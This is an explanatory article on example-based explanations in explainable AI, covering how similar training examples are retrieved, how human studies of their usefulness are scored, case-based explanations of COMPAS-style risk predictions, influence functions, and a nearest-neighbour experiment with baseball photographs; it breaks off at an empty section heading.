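# Do similar examples help people and AI critics judge a model's predictions?

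## Similar examples as explanations, and how to measure whether they help

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing stored examples, usually from the model's training data, that are related to the new case in some chosen way, most often by similarity. A program that estimates the price of a house, for instance, can show a few similar houses and what they sold for. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the field of research on making models' outputs understandable to the people who use them. Someone who compares the new case with the old ones may also notice that the model has made a mistake.

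A typical trial comes from an experiment in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers told volunteers that a robot called Sam had learned to recognise birds. Sam was actually an image classifier trained on about 6,000 photographs of 200 species. In the trial, a volunteer sees a photograph of a bird, Sam's guess of Myrtle Warbler, and the five training photographs of Myrtle Warblers most similar to the new one. The volunteer then answers yes or no to the question "Is this bird a Myrtle Warbler?" Each volunteer answers thirty such questions.

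The volunteers were not bird experts and were told not to look anything up, so the five photographs were most of their evidence. A volunteer might reject a wrong label after noticing that all five warblers have a wing bar and the new bird doesn't. But many species look alike, so five near-matches can also make a wrong label look right. Only an experiment can show which happens more often, and the answer depends a good deal on how the experimenters choose the photographs, what they compare the result with, and what they ask the judge, who is the person (or sometimes a second model) deciding whether the prediction is right.

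### Finding the neighbours

The search for similar examples compares lists of numbers, one for each example. For a table of data, these can be the values in the columns, such as age, weight and units of alcohol. For a photograph, researchers usually take the values that appear in one of the network's inner layers when it processes the image. Each list is a point in the feature space. Nguyen and colleagues used 2,048 numbers for each photograph, taken from near the end of the classifier.

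The computer next measures the distance between the new case's list and each stored example's list. It usually uses the straight-line distance, which it finds by subtracting the lists number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. It then ranks the stored examples by distance and shows the closest few. The closest is called the nearest neighbour.

Suppose a model describes each photograph by only two numbers. The new photograph sits at (2, 2), and the training data hold three others.

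| Stored photograph | Species | Position | Distance from (2, 2) | Distance if the second number counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Myrtle Warbler | (3, 5) | 3.16 | 9.06 |
| B | Myrtle Warbler | (6, 3) | 4.12 | 5.00 |
| C | Pine Warbler | (4, 4) | 2.83 | 6.32 |

For A the differences are 1 and 3, so the distance is the square root of 1 + 9, or 3.16. C is the nearest neighbour. If the model answers "Myrtle Warbler" and the designers show only predicted-class neighbours (the nearest ones from the class the model predicted), the judge sees A and B and doesn't learn that C, a Pine Warbler, is closer. The designers could also show C as a rival-class neighbour (one from another class that the model ranked as likely). Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a separate group of volunteers, who saw one photograph from each of the model's five most likely species.

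The last column of the table shows that the ranking of neighbours depends on how distance is measured. If differences in the second number count three times as much, B becomes the nearest neighbour and A drops to last. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, proposed getting such weights from the model itself. Their program changes the new case slightly, one feature at a time, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a linear formula to the results and uses the coefficients as weights, so stored cases count as close when they match the new case on the features that most affect the model's output near the new case.

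Which example counts as "the most similar" depends on several choices, and the literature has not settled on the best ones. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note in their survey, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, that distances between raw inputs mostly describe the data, whereas distances in an inner layer at least involve the model. They find no agreement on which is better. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, lists three ways to decide which neighbours to include: take everything within a fixed distance and report the mix of outcomes, take a set number whatever their labels, or take a set number that share one particular label. The bird trial uses the third.

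Near neighbours are not the only examples worth showing, and the survey by Poché and colleagues separates several kinds that are easy to run together:

- A nearest neighbour is a stored example close to the case under judgement.
- A prototype is typical of a whole class or data set, and can be the same whatever the case.
- A counterexample from another class is the closest stored example to which the model gives a different answer; it hints at where the model draws the line.
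- An influential example is one whose removal from the training data would change the model or its output the most, which is a different thing from looking like the case.

### From case-based reasoning to tests with people

The idea of explaining a prediction with similar examples comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. Such a program can explain its answer by showing the retrieved case, because the answer was based on it. A neural network doesn't retrieve a case, so it has no comparable explanation to offer. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, date the first true pairings of neural networks with case-based reasoning to 1999, when a South Korean group used a network for predictions and a store of cases for explanations. In the same year, Caruana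 and colleagues proposed explaining a network's predictions of pneumonia deaths by finding the past patients whose values in the network's hidden layer were most similar. They reported no trials with users.

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, built a system that estimated blood alcohol and found that people rated explanations by similar cases significantly more convincing than explanations by rules. According to Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, participants read a prediction that a drinker was over or under the limit, along with a similar drinker, a rule or nothing, and rated how convincing it was.

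Convincingness is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps a judge, since an explanation that convinces people of wrong predictions does harm. Several early studies relied on it or on users' confidence. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, asked 30 staff and students of their department which of two past cases better convinced them of a prediction about whether a drinker was over the limit. In one pairing, 27 of the 30 preferred a borderline case, such as someone who had drunk less than the person in question but was still over the limit, to one chosen by hand-written scoring rules. Borderline cases are a sensible way to argue for a verdict, but every prediction in the test was correct, so the study doesn't show whether they would have been just as persuasive for wrong predictions. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil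 Confidence is by Being Right*, reported from a preliminary trial that notes of caution, added when the system was uncertain, appeared to damage users' confidence. They treated this as a drawback, but lower confidence in a doubtful prediction may be right for a user who has to catch errors.

The study by Gates and colleagues shows that the habit has lasted. Its 89 participants saw predictions for twelve drinkers and rated the explanations. About half of the predictions were wrong. When the nearest neighbour was shown with a counterexample from the other side of the limit, participants found it less convincing and trusted the system less than when it was shown alone. The study doesn't show whether the counterexample helped anyone recognise the wrong predictions, because participants gave ratings but didn't judge whether each prediction was correct.

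Tests of any kind were rare. In a passage headed "The Embarrassment of User Testing", Keane and Kenny reported finding fewer than five papers with adequate user testing of the claim that cases make models easier to interpret. They had checked 1,102 search results by title and abstract, read 90 papers in full, and judged that 34 of those described a true pairing of a network with a case base. Fewer than five is very few even out of 34. Others, including Dodge, compare that figure with all 1,102, which is a little unfair because most of those were screened out before a full reading.

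Papers in explainable AI as a whole also seem to rarely test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers from the past decade. They could confirm that 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation on people. They checked only papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases such as "user evaluation", so they must have missed some. They point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

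### What to ask the judge

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 experiments with people and found that every measure of understanding tested how well people know the model's errors, the model's answers, or the true answers. Each of these corresponds to a task for the judge.

In the accept-or-reject task, the judge sees the input and the model's prediction and says whether the prediction is right. The bird trial uses this task, which most directly tests whether the judge can detect errors.

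In the prediction task, the judge doesn't see the model's answer and has to guess what it will be, or whether it will be correct. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people looked at a picture and predicted whether a classifier would label it as being about baseball. One group also saw the picture's four nearest neighbours in two of the three rounds. A person can do well at this task without knowing whether the picture is really about baseball. For example, someone who learns that the classifier labels all green fields as baseball can predict both its mistakes and its correct answers.

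In the remaining task, the judge makes the decision themselves, with the model's prediction as advice. When there are only two possible answers, this is the same as accepting or rejecting the prediction, as Chen and colleagues point out, because rejecting "over the limit" means answering "under the limit". With 200 bird species, the tasks differ, because a judge can correctly reject "Myrtle Warbler" without knowing which species the bird is.

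Results from one task do not carry over to another. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that testing how well people guess a model's output can give a misleading picture of how well they will make decisions with its help.

### Scoring the answers

A single percentage of correct verdicts doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes, so a careful study reports two percentages. Accuracy when the model is right is the share of right predictions that the judge accepts, and accuracy when the model is wrong is the share of wrong predictions that the judge rejects. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong prediction.

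Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. They have people answer once alone and again after seeing the model's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts only the cases in which someone switched from the right answer to the model's wrong one. This isolates the influence of the advice by excluding people who made the same mistake as the model from the start, since we can't tell whether they relied on the advice. People in the bird trial didn't answer alone first, so only the broader definition applies there.

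The two accuracies combine according to how often the model is right. Let p be that share, a the share of right predictions that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong ones. Then

overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

An explanation may only make people say yes more often. In a hypothetical case, a judge accepts 70% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones without examples. With examples, the judge accepts 85% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. The gap is 20 points both times, so the judge has become no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

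| Share of predictions that are right | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 80% | +12 points |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 30% | 56% | 50% | −6 points |

In general, if acceptance of right and wrong predictions rises by the same amount d, overall accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d, so it rises when the model is right more than half the time and falls when it is right less often. A researcher with a good model could therefore report the top row as a success for examples, and one who had picked mostly hard cases could report the bottom row as a failure, even though the judges behaved identically in both.

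This is why *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow a model from how well they distinguish the situations in which they should. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a model is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which predictions they follow. One of the warning signs in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), that people accept advice more often than the system is right, also doesn't account for which predictions they accept. The invented judge in the top row doesn't trigger this warning, accepting 83% of all predictions from a model that is right 90% of the time, but still lets 65% of the errors through.

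The mix of trials matters for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues drew their photographs from equal pools of right and wrong predictions, which is a good way to study discrimination because a general tendency to answer yes or no barely improves accuracy. But their model was right on 88.59% of the test photographs, so overall accuracy at judging predictions in the experiment does not predict accuracy in use, where the model's errors would be much rarer.

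### What to compare with

Any score needs to be compared with the score of people who saw something else. The obvious comparison is with people who saw the same input and prediction but no explanation. Many studies leave this group out and compare one explanation with another, as the bird experiment did with two sets of neighbours. That can show which explanation is better, but not whether either is better than none. This matters because in an earlier study of bird photographs, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people who saw nearest neighbours caught fewer of the model's errors than people who saw no neighbours. It is even worse to compare an explanation with a poorly made one. Suh and colleagues found evaluations in which the rival explanation contained grammatical errors or flawed logic.

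A second group should see the model's confidence score and no examples. Most classifiers already produce such a score, and if it helps as much as five photographs do, the photographs are hard to justify. Bansal and colleagues ran this comparison with 1,626 people, who judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test. Highlighted words and written arguments gave no significant improvement over the confidence score alone. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, much like the invented judge above. These explanations were not example-based, so the result is only a reason to suspect that examples would do no better. Nguyen and colleagues write that they hid the confidence scores to avoid bias, but the sample screens in their paper include them; for example, Sam guesses Myrtle Warbler "with 90%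 confidence". If the volunteers saw those numbers, they had more than the photographs to base their judgments on.

People might also trust a label more simply because pictures accompany it, and random examples help test for this. Showing pictures from anywhere in the training data tests whether their content matters at all. Random pictures from the predicted class are a stricter control. They give the judge a general idea of what a Myrtle Warbler looks like, so any further benefit from the nearest neighbours must come from their closeness. Nguyen and colleagues ran the less strict check on a network they had trained to compare two photographs, and the network almost never took a random bird for the same species. They did not repeat the check with people.

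The final comparisons are with the model alone and the person alone. A person and a model show complementary performance when together they are more accurate than either alone. Bansal and colleagues collected earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the model alone would nearly always have done better. In one study, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000. In the accept-or-reject task, a judge who always accepts is equivalent to the model alone. If the model is right 90% of the time, that judge scores 90%, ten points more than the invented judge who looked at the examples, but catches none of the model's errors.

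## Risk scores for defendants: what similar cases say about a model

COMPAS is a commercial program that helps American judges estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a simpler model on COMPAS data and explained its predictions to people in four ways. In one kind of explanation, participants read that the training data held 10 people identical to the defendant, Iliana, and that 6 of them had reoffended.

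This is an example-based explanation that reports the examples only as a count. It seems to give the reason for the prediction, but the model did not look up those ten people to make that prediction. The explanation is therefore a doubtful account of how the model works, though it could still help someone notice that a prediction is wrong.

### How fair people found the explanations

The model was a logistic regression. It adds up one number for each of the defendant's attributes and turns the total, s, into a probability of reoffending:

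probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

When s is above zero, the probability is above 50% and the model predicts that the defendant will reoffend. The attributes were age group, race, number of prior convictions, whether the defendant had any juvenile convictions, and whether the charge was a felony. The model was right 67.1% of the time.

Participants saw one of these explanations:

- Input influence: rows of plus and minus signs for how much each attribute counts in the model.
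- Demographic: for each attribute, the share of similar people in the training data who had the predicted outcome (for example, of everyone with no juvenile convictions).
- Sensitivity: the changes to a single attribute that would reverse the prediction.
- Case-based: the share of identical people in the training data who had the predicted outcome or, if nobody was identical, the nearest neighbour and what that person did.

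In September 2018 the researchers recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read about six defendants and guessed whether each would reoffend, then saw the model's prediction with its explanation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

Participants rated the case-based explanation as less fair than the input-influence explanation (p = 0.06) and the demographic one (p = 0.08). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the kind of explanation had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race. The paper's conclusion that people see case-based explanation as "generally less fair" is stronger than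 this evidence supports.

Some of the low ratings may have been sensible. One participant complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended, which is a good reason to doubt a prediction. The study also included defendants for whom the model would have given the opposite answer if their race had been different. Changing race moved the total s by 0.177, so this could happen only when s was within 0.177 of zero, a probability between about 46% and 54%. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with case-based explanations than with input influence, although that difference also just missed significance (p = 0.07). The researchers had expected a larger gap with case-based explanations because, when the probability is near 50%, only a small majority of the identical people,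 or no majority, had the predicted outcome.

The four kinds of explanation came from an earlier study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018). It used invented stories in which a computer turns someone down, and no real model made the decisions. In one story, Sarah doesn't qualify for the cheapest car insurance, and the insurer tells her about Claire, a similar driver who had an accident the following year.

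In one of their online experiments, 325 people saw one kind of explanation throughout, or none. The kind of explanation mostly made no significant difference to how just they found the decisions. Another 65 people saw all four kinds applied to the same person. They consistently rated the case-based explanation below the sensitivity one, and sometimes below the others. So people disliked case-based explanations mainly when they could compare them with other kinds, which someone who has been refused a loan usually can't do.

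Dodge, who also led the 2019 study, cites both experiments as evidence that users dislike case-based explanations, but they are fairly weak evidence for that. Participants weren't asked in either experiment whether a prediction was right, so the results can't show whether similar cases help people catch errors.

### Dodge's objection

The better part of Dodge's argument doesn't depend on what people like. It starts from soundness, the degree to which what an explanation says about the model is true of it, and goes roughly as follows:

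1. Someone who reads that 6 of 10 identical people reoffended will take this as the model's reason for its prediction.
2. It would be the reason if the model were a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar stored cases and goes with the majority.
3. A logistic regression works differently. Training uses all the records to set the model's coefficients, and after that the model needs only the coefficients.
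4. What decides the prediction is which side of the decision boundary the defendant falls on. The boundary is the line in feature space where the model's answer changes (here, where s is zero).
5. The neighbours relate the defendant to the training data and leave the boundary out. The explanation is therefore unsound for any model that doesn't work by nearest neighbours or something similar.

Such an explanation can even contradict the prediction it is supposed to explain. In the 2019 study, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome in 16% of the test cases. In 24% the share was between 45% and 55%, which hardly supports either answer. (The two groups overlap.)

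The attributes allow only 5 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 200 profiles, and the model has about a dozen coefficients for all of them. It gives a felony charge the same weight for a teenager as for a sixty-year-old. If felony charges matter more for one age group than for another, the model's estimates will be inaccurate for some profiles, and a few will fall on the wrong side of 50%.

But this is also why the contradictions could be useful to a judge. Suppose the model predicts that someone will reoffend, but 70 of the 100 identical people in the training data did not. The prediction is probably wrong, and the judge should reject it. The judge can use the count to detect the error because it doesn't come from the model's coefficients. Dodge is right that the count is a bad description of the model, but someone who only has to accept or reject the prediction may not need one.

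The number of similar cases does need to be large enough. If the true reoffending rate for people with Iliana's profile were 50%, there would still be a 38% chance that six or more out of ten would reoffend.

Dodge raises two further problems with distance. First, the same distance can matter a great deal near the model's decision boundary, where a small difference changes the prediction, but may not matter at all farther away. Second, distance covers only the attributes in the data. Iliana's ten matches are identical to her on five attributes, and one participant in the 2019 study asked whether anyone would be identical "if more things [were] considered". The model is also limited to those five attributes, but a phrase like "10 identical people" makes this limit easy to forget.

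To show similar cases, the system's operator must still have the training data and be allowed to show it. A detailed record can also identify a person even without a name.

### Letting the neighbours decide

One reply to Dodge is to measure distance in the model's own feature space. The final layer of a neural network computes its answer from the numbers in the layer before it, so cases that are close together in that earlier layer usually get similar outputs. The neighbours then reflect something the model has learned, but they don't show where the model's decision boundary is, and a close neighbour may lie on the other side of it.

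A more thorough reply is to change the model so that the neighbours make the decision. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, then run all the training data through it once more and store the numbers from the layer just before the output. For a new case, they discard the network's own answer, find the stored examples with the most similar numbers, and take a majority vote of their labels. Those examples are a sound explanation of the prediction because their votes determined it.

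This does little harm to accuracy. Su and colleagues tested the method with seven language models. With four (Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B), which had no extra training on the two tasks, it did much better than the models' own answers. With three older and smaller models, which had been trained on the tasks, it made little difference to accuracy.

| Task | Network | Network's accuracy | Change with nearest-neighbour vote |
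|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements | BART-large | 80.85% | +0.74 points |
| Toxic statements | DeBERTa-large | 82.77% | +0.96 points |
| Toxic statements | Flan-T5-large | 81.38% | 0.00 points |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | BART-large | 90.28% | +0.11 points |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | DeBERTa-large | 91.75% | −0.77 points |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Flan-T5-large | 90.85% | −0.62 points |

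Accuracy can hide a change in the kind of error, though. With DeBERTa-large, the vote flagged a smaller share of the toxic statements than the network did, by 5.6 percentage points, but a larger share of the statements it flagged were toxic.

The drawback is that the vote is a different model from the original network. Su and colleagues state clearly that the vote can disagree with the network and doesn't explain it. A company can't use this method to learn why its existing network rejected someone, unless it is willing to replace the network's output with the vote.

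The explanation is also incomplete unless it shows every example that voted. If 50 examples vote and the user sees only five, the majority among the five may differ from the majority among the 50. A model that uses only five examples can show all of them but may be less accurate.

Su and colleagues also looked for sets of training examples whose removal would reverse a decision. For toxic statements, the median set contained 211 examples. A handful of neighbours would therefore show a user only a small part of the training data supporting each decision, and removing the nearest one would usually not reverse it.

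Su and colleagues answer Binns and Dodge by pointing out that none of the case-based explanations in those studies was sound. Soundness probably wouldn't have changed the ratings, because the participants couldn't check it. They complained about small numbers, narrow majorities and being judged by what somebody else did, and all of those complaints would apply to a real nearest-neighbour classifier. A majority vote between two outcomes does rule out the contradictions, since at least half of the voters must agree with the prediction, but it still allows a vote of 51 to 49. Su and colleagues haven't yet tested their explanations on users.

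### Ranking examples by influence

The remaining reply is to keep the original model and stop using similarity. The ten people identical to Iliana did affect her prediction through the coefficients, which were fitted to data that included their records. So one can ask how her prediction would change if a given record were left out of the training data.

Retraining the model without each record in turn would answer this exactly, but it is far too slow for most models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics to modern machine learning. For a training example z and a new case t,

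influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The terms are as follows:

- L is the loss, a penalty that is large when the model gives a low probability to an example's label. To explain a prediction, one uses the predicted label for t.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (the coefficients, in a logistic regression), which shows how quickly the loss on z would rise if that parameter increased.
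- ∇L(t) is the same list for the new case. The raised T means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, enlarges changes that the other training examples hardly resist and shrinks those that would make the model fit them much worse.

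The formula comes from giving z slightly more weight in training. The best parameters then shift in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and multiplying by ∇L(t) gives the effect on the loss for the new case. Removing z from a training set of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the loss on the new case changes by about −influence/n. A negative influence therefore means that z supported the prediction, though some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence.

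Iliana's case shows how this differs from similarity. For a logistic regression, Koh and Liang's formula reduces to a product of three factors, with a plus or minus sign. The first is the model's error on the training example, which is one minus the probability it gives to what that person actually did. The second is the same quantity for the new case. The third depends only on the two people's attributes, so it is the same positive number, c, for all ten identical people. The sign of the product depends on whether the person in the training example did what the model predicts for Iliana. Suppose the model gives her a 60% chance of reoffending.

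| Identical people | Number | Model's error on each | Influence of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 6 | 0.4 | −0.4 × 0.4 × c = −0.16c | −0.96c |
| Did not reoffend | 4 | 0.6 | +0.4 × 0.6 × c = +0.24c | +0.96c |

All ten are equally similar to Iliana, at distance zero, but their influence differs. Each of the four who didn't reoffend lowers her score one and a half times as much as each of the six who did raises it. The totals cancel because the model's 60% matches the group's reoffending rate. If the model had given Iliana 80%, the ten would have lowered her score on balance.

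People who are not much like Iliana also influence her prediction, because their records helped to set the same coefficients. Those with surprising outcomes can affect it more than her exact matches do. Koh and Liang found that an image of a handwritten 7 in the training data made a model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model represented them very differently. A search for the second image's nearest neighbours would not have found the first.

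For a logistic regression on digits, the formula's estimates closely matched the results of retraining without each example. The derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks. For large models, H is also too big to compute without further approximations.

Doubts about the method's results for language models have grown since then. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) review studies in which the top-ranked examples mostly shared words with the test input, and one in which large influence scores came with negligible changes in behaviour. They propose measuring how training examples influence a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as "evil", instead of a single output. They checked the rankings by removing the top examples, retraining the model and measuring the trait again,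 which is a much more convincing test than judging whether the examples seem relevant. Their method did best on all four data sets they tried with the model Qwen2.5-7B. But it is meant for finding bad training data, so a person judging a single prediction would need something else.

### Testing the choice of examples

An explanation can look reasonable and have nothing to do with the model. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They ranked all the training examples by relevance to a test case, once with a trained model and once with a model with random parameters. The random model makes poor predictions for quite different reasons, so a ranking that describes the model should change. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the method's ranking depends little on the model.

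Distance between raw inputs automatically fails the test because it doesn't depend on the model. The search for people identical to Iliana has this problem, since it would have returned the same ten people for any model trained on the same data. Distance in a network's last hidden layer passed. Distance across all the hidden layers together failed because, on some data sets, the rankings from the trained and random models had a correlation above 0.7.

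Hanawa and colleagues added two tests of whether the examples would seem plausible to a user. In the same-class test, the top-ranked example must have the label that the model predicted. For the same-subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a model to tell those apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test case. If one large class contains cats and frogs, the top-ranked example for a cat should be another cat. They ran the tests on six data sets of images, text and tables.

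| Way of ranking examples | Depends on the model? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Distance across all hidden layers | Not reliably | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Influence | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Angle between gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence did badly because a few unusual training examples have very large gradients, so they ranked highest for many test cases regardless of class. The last method in the table, which Hanawa and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the two gradients and comparing only their directions.

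The method's 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient of an example depends on its label. The method therefore uses the predicted label of the new case and the labels of the training examples, which gives examples with matching labels an advantage regardless of their contents. The 75.3% on subclasses is better evidence that the method finds similar examples, because the labels it uses don't distinguish the subclasses.

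Passing the random-model check is also a low bar. It shows that the examples depend on the model in some way, but they could still be a poor guide to its answers. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure this more directly, with two quantities:

- Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same prediction from the model.
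- Sufficiency is the probability that another case to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if it has a different explanation of its own.

Suppose that an explanation consists of the single nearest neighbour, and that a stored defendant called Paul is the nearest neighbour of 20 new defendants. The model predicts that 15 of them will reoffend and that 5 won't. Consistency is 75% (15/20) for each of the 15 and 25% (5/20) for each of the 5. Calculating sufficiency requires a rule for when Paul "applies" to a case, such as counting everyone within a fixed distance of him. If 40 defendants are within that distance and the model predicts that 24 of them will reoffend, sufficiency is 60% for a defendant predicted to reoffend. A low figure means that knowing the neighbour doesn't help much in predicting what the model will do.

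Both measures compare the model's predictions with each other, not with the true outcomes. A logistic regression gives identical people identical predictions, so an explanation made up of the people identical to Iliana would score 100% on both measures even if nine of the ten had done the opposite of what the model predicted. The contradictions in 16% of cases were disagreements between the model and the recorded outcomes, so they don't count against the explanation on these measures. Dodge would still say, correctly, that the group isn't how the model reached its answer.

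Researchers can estimate the measures only if explanations repeat, which happens easily with 200 profiles. But a set of five photographs chosen from thousands may never appear twice, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no amount of data is enough to distinguish a perfect explainer from one that is right half the time. Researchers would first have to group similar explanations. The results also depend on the population, so an explanation that is reliable for one court's defendants might be less reliable for another's.

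### What the retrieval rule leaves out

The same-class test checks whether the example's label matches the model's prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. A method that always passes will therefore explain a wrong prediction of "cat" with a picture of a cat. Hanawa and colleagues want this because they fear that users who see a dog offered as the reason for "cat" will stop trusting a good model. But the picture of a dog might be especially useful to someone looking for errors.

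Many systems guarantee the same agreement by showing only neighbours from the predicted class, as in the trial with the five Myrtle Warblers. The examples' labels then always match the prediction, so a judge can learn nothing from those labels beyond the prediction itself.

With unrestricted neighbours, the labels can help show whether a prediction is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and at least four of the five nearest neighbours share the predicted label for 90% of its right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones.

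| What the judge sees | Chance that the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|
| The prediction alone | 20% |
| At least four of five unrestricted neighbours agree | 12% |
| Fewer than four agree | 56% |
| Five predicted-class neighbours, judged by their labels | 20% |

A judge who sees fewer than four matching labels should reject the prediction. That warning can't appear when all the neighbours come from the predicted class, because their labels always match. Neighbours from rival classes don't restore the warning, since the retrieval rule fixes their labels too, but they do show the judge which other answers the model rated as likely.

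The only remaining evidence is how closely the examples resemble the new case. A system could report this as a number, such as the distance to the nearest predicted-class neighbour compared with the distance to the nearest example from any other class. Usually, though, the judge has to assess the resemblance by eye. This can work with bird photographs, which contain much more than a label, because a judge may spot a wing bar that the classifier overlooked. It can't work for Iliana, because the examples' records are identical to hers. Under the predicted-class rule, a participant would have seen the six people with those records who reoffended, but not the four who didn't.

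## Predicting a classifier's answers from similar examples

Microsoft's design guidance says that example-based explanations help users understand a system's reasoning and so predict its behaviour. The prediction task tests this, since someone who has learned how the model behaves should be better at guessing its answers. But a judge can also improve because the examples give away the answer, or because they teach the judge about dogs or birds and very little about the model.

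### Baseball photographs

The baseball experiment in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, by Kimberly Glasgow and three colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, tested nearest neighbours directly. The classifier used a ready-made image network to turn each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to decide from those numbers whether the photograph was about baseball. To find neighbours, the researchers reduced each photograph's 4,096 numbers to two, its position on a flat map of all 9,023 photographs, and took the four closest to a given photograph. The classifier didn't use the map, so these neighbours are only a rough guide to which photographs it treats alike.

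The 149 participants each went through three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball, guessed whether the classifier would label it as baseball, and then learned the classifier's answer. One group saw the four neighbours in the second and third blocks. The table gives the average number of correct guesses out of 20.

| Block | Control group | Group with neighbours |
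|---|---|---|
| First (nobody sees neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The gain in the third block, 1.5 photographs or 7.5 percentage points, is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001), but people could have scored almost as well as the group with neighbours without thinking about the classifier. The researchers had picked the photographs so that the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 in each block. Almost everyone could recognise baseball, so anyone who assumed that the classifier was always right would have scored about 14. The control group scored less than that, and the group with neighbours scored barely more.

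The control group probably lost points by predicting errors in the wrong places. Someone who expects six errors in every 20 photographs but picks them at random will average only 11.6 correct predictions. So the neighbours may have helped people find the errors, or they may just have led people to predict fewer of them. Glasgow and colleagues give only total scores, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

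People seem to have treated the neighbours as votes, expecting the classifier to answer "baseball" if three of the four showed baseball. For each photograph, the researchers compared the gain from neighbours with the share of the four that belonged to the class the classifier chose. Participants did better when that share was higher and worse when it was lower. The paper's abstract describes this as an effect of how similar the neighbours were, but the researchers measured whether the neighbours' classes matched the classifier's answer, not how much they looked like the photograph.

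People's own labels for the photographs were also less accurate when they saw neighbours. In the first block, the group that would later see neighbours labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. With neighbours on the screen, this fell to 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the control group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, only 56% of those shown neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of the control group. The drop was largest when some of the neighbours came from the wrong class. Some participants may have confused the two questions, since they had to give both their own label and the one they expected from the classifier for every photograph. If the shift was real, though, neighbours can weaken a judge's best evidence for rejecting a wrong label such as "baseball", which is that the picture plainly shows something else.

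Participants who saw neighbours wrote more about the classifier in their comments and less about details of the photograph. Some high scorers formed a theory of how the classifier worked. One decided that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves. But the neighbours stayed on the screen while participants guessed, so the experiment doesn't show whether people learned anything they could use without the neighbours.

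### Studying the examples first

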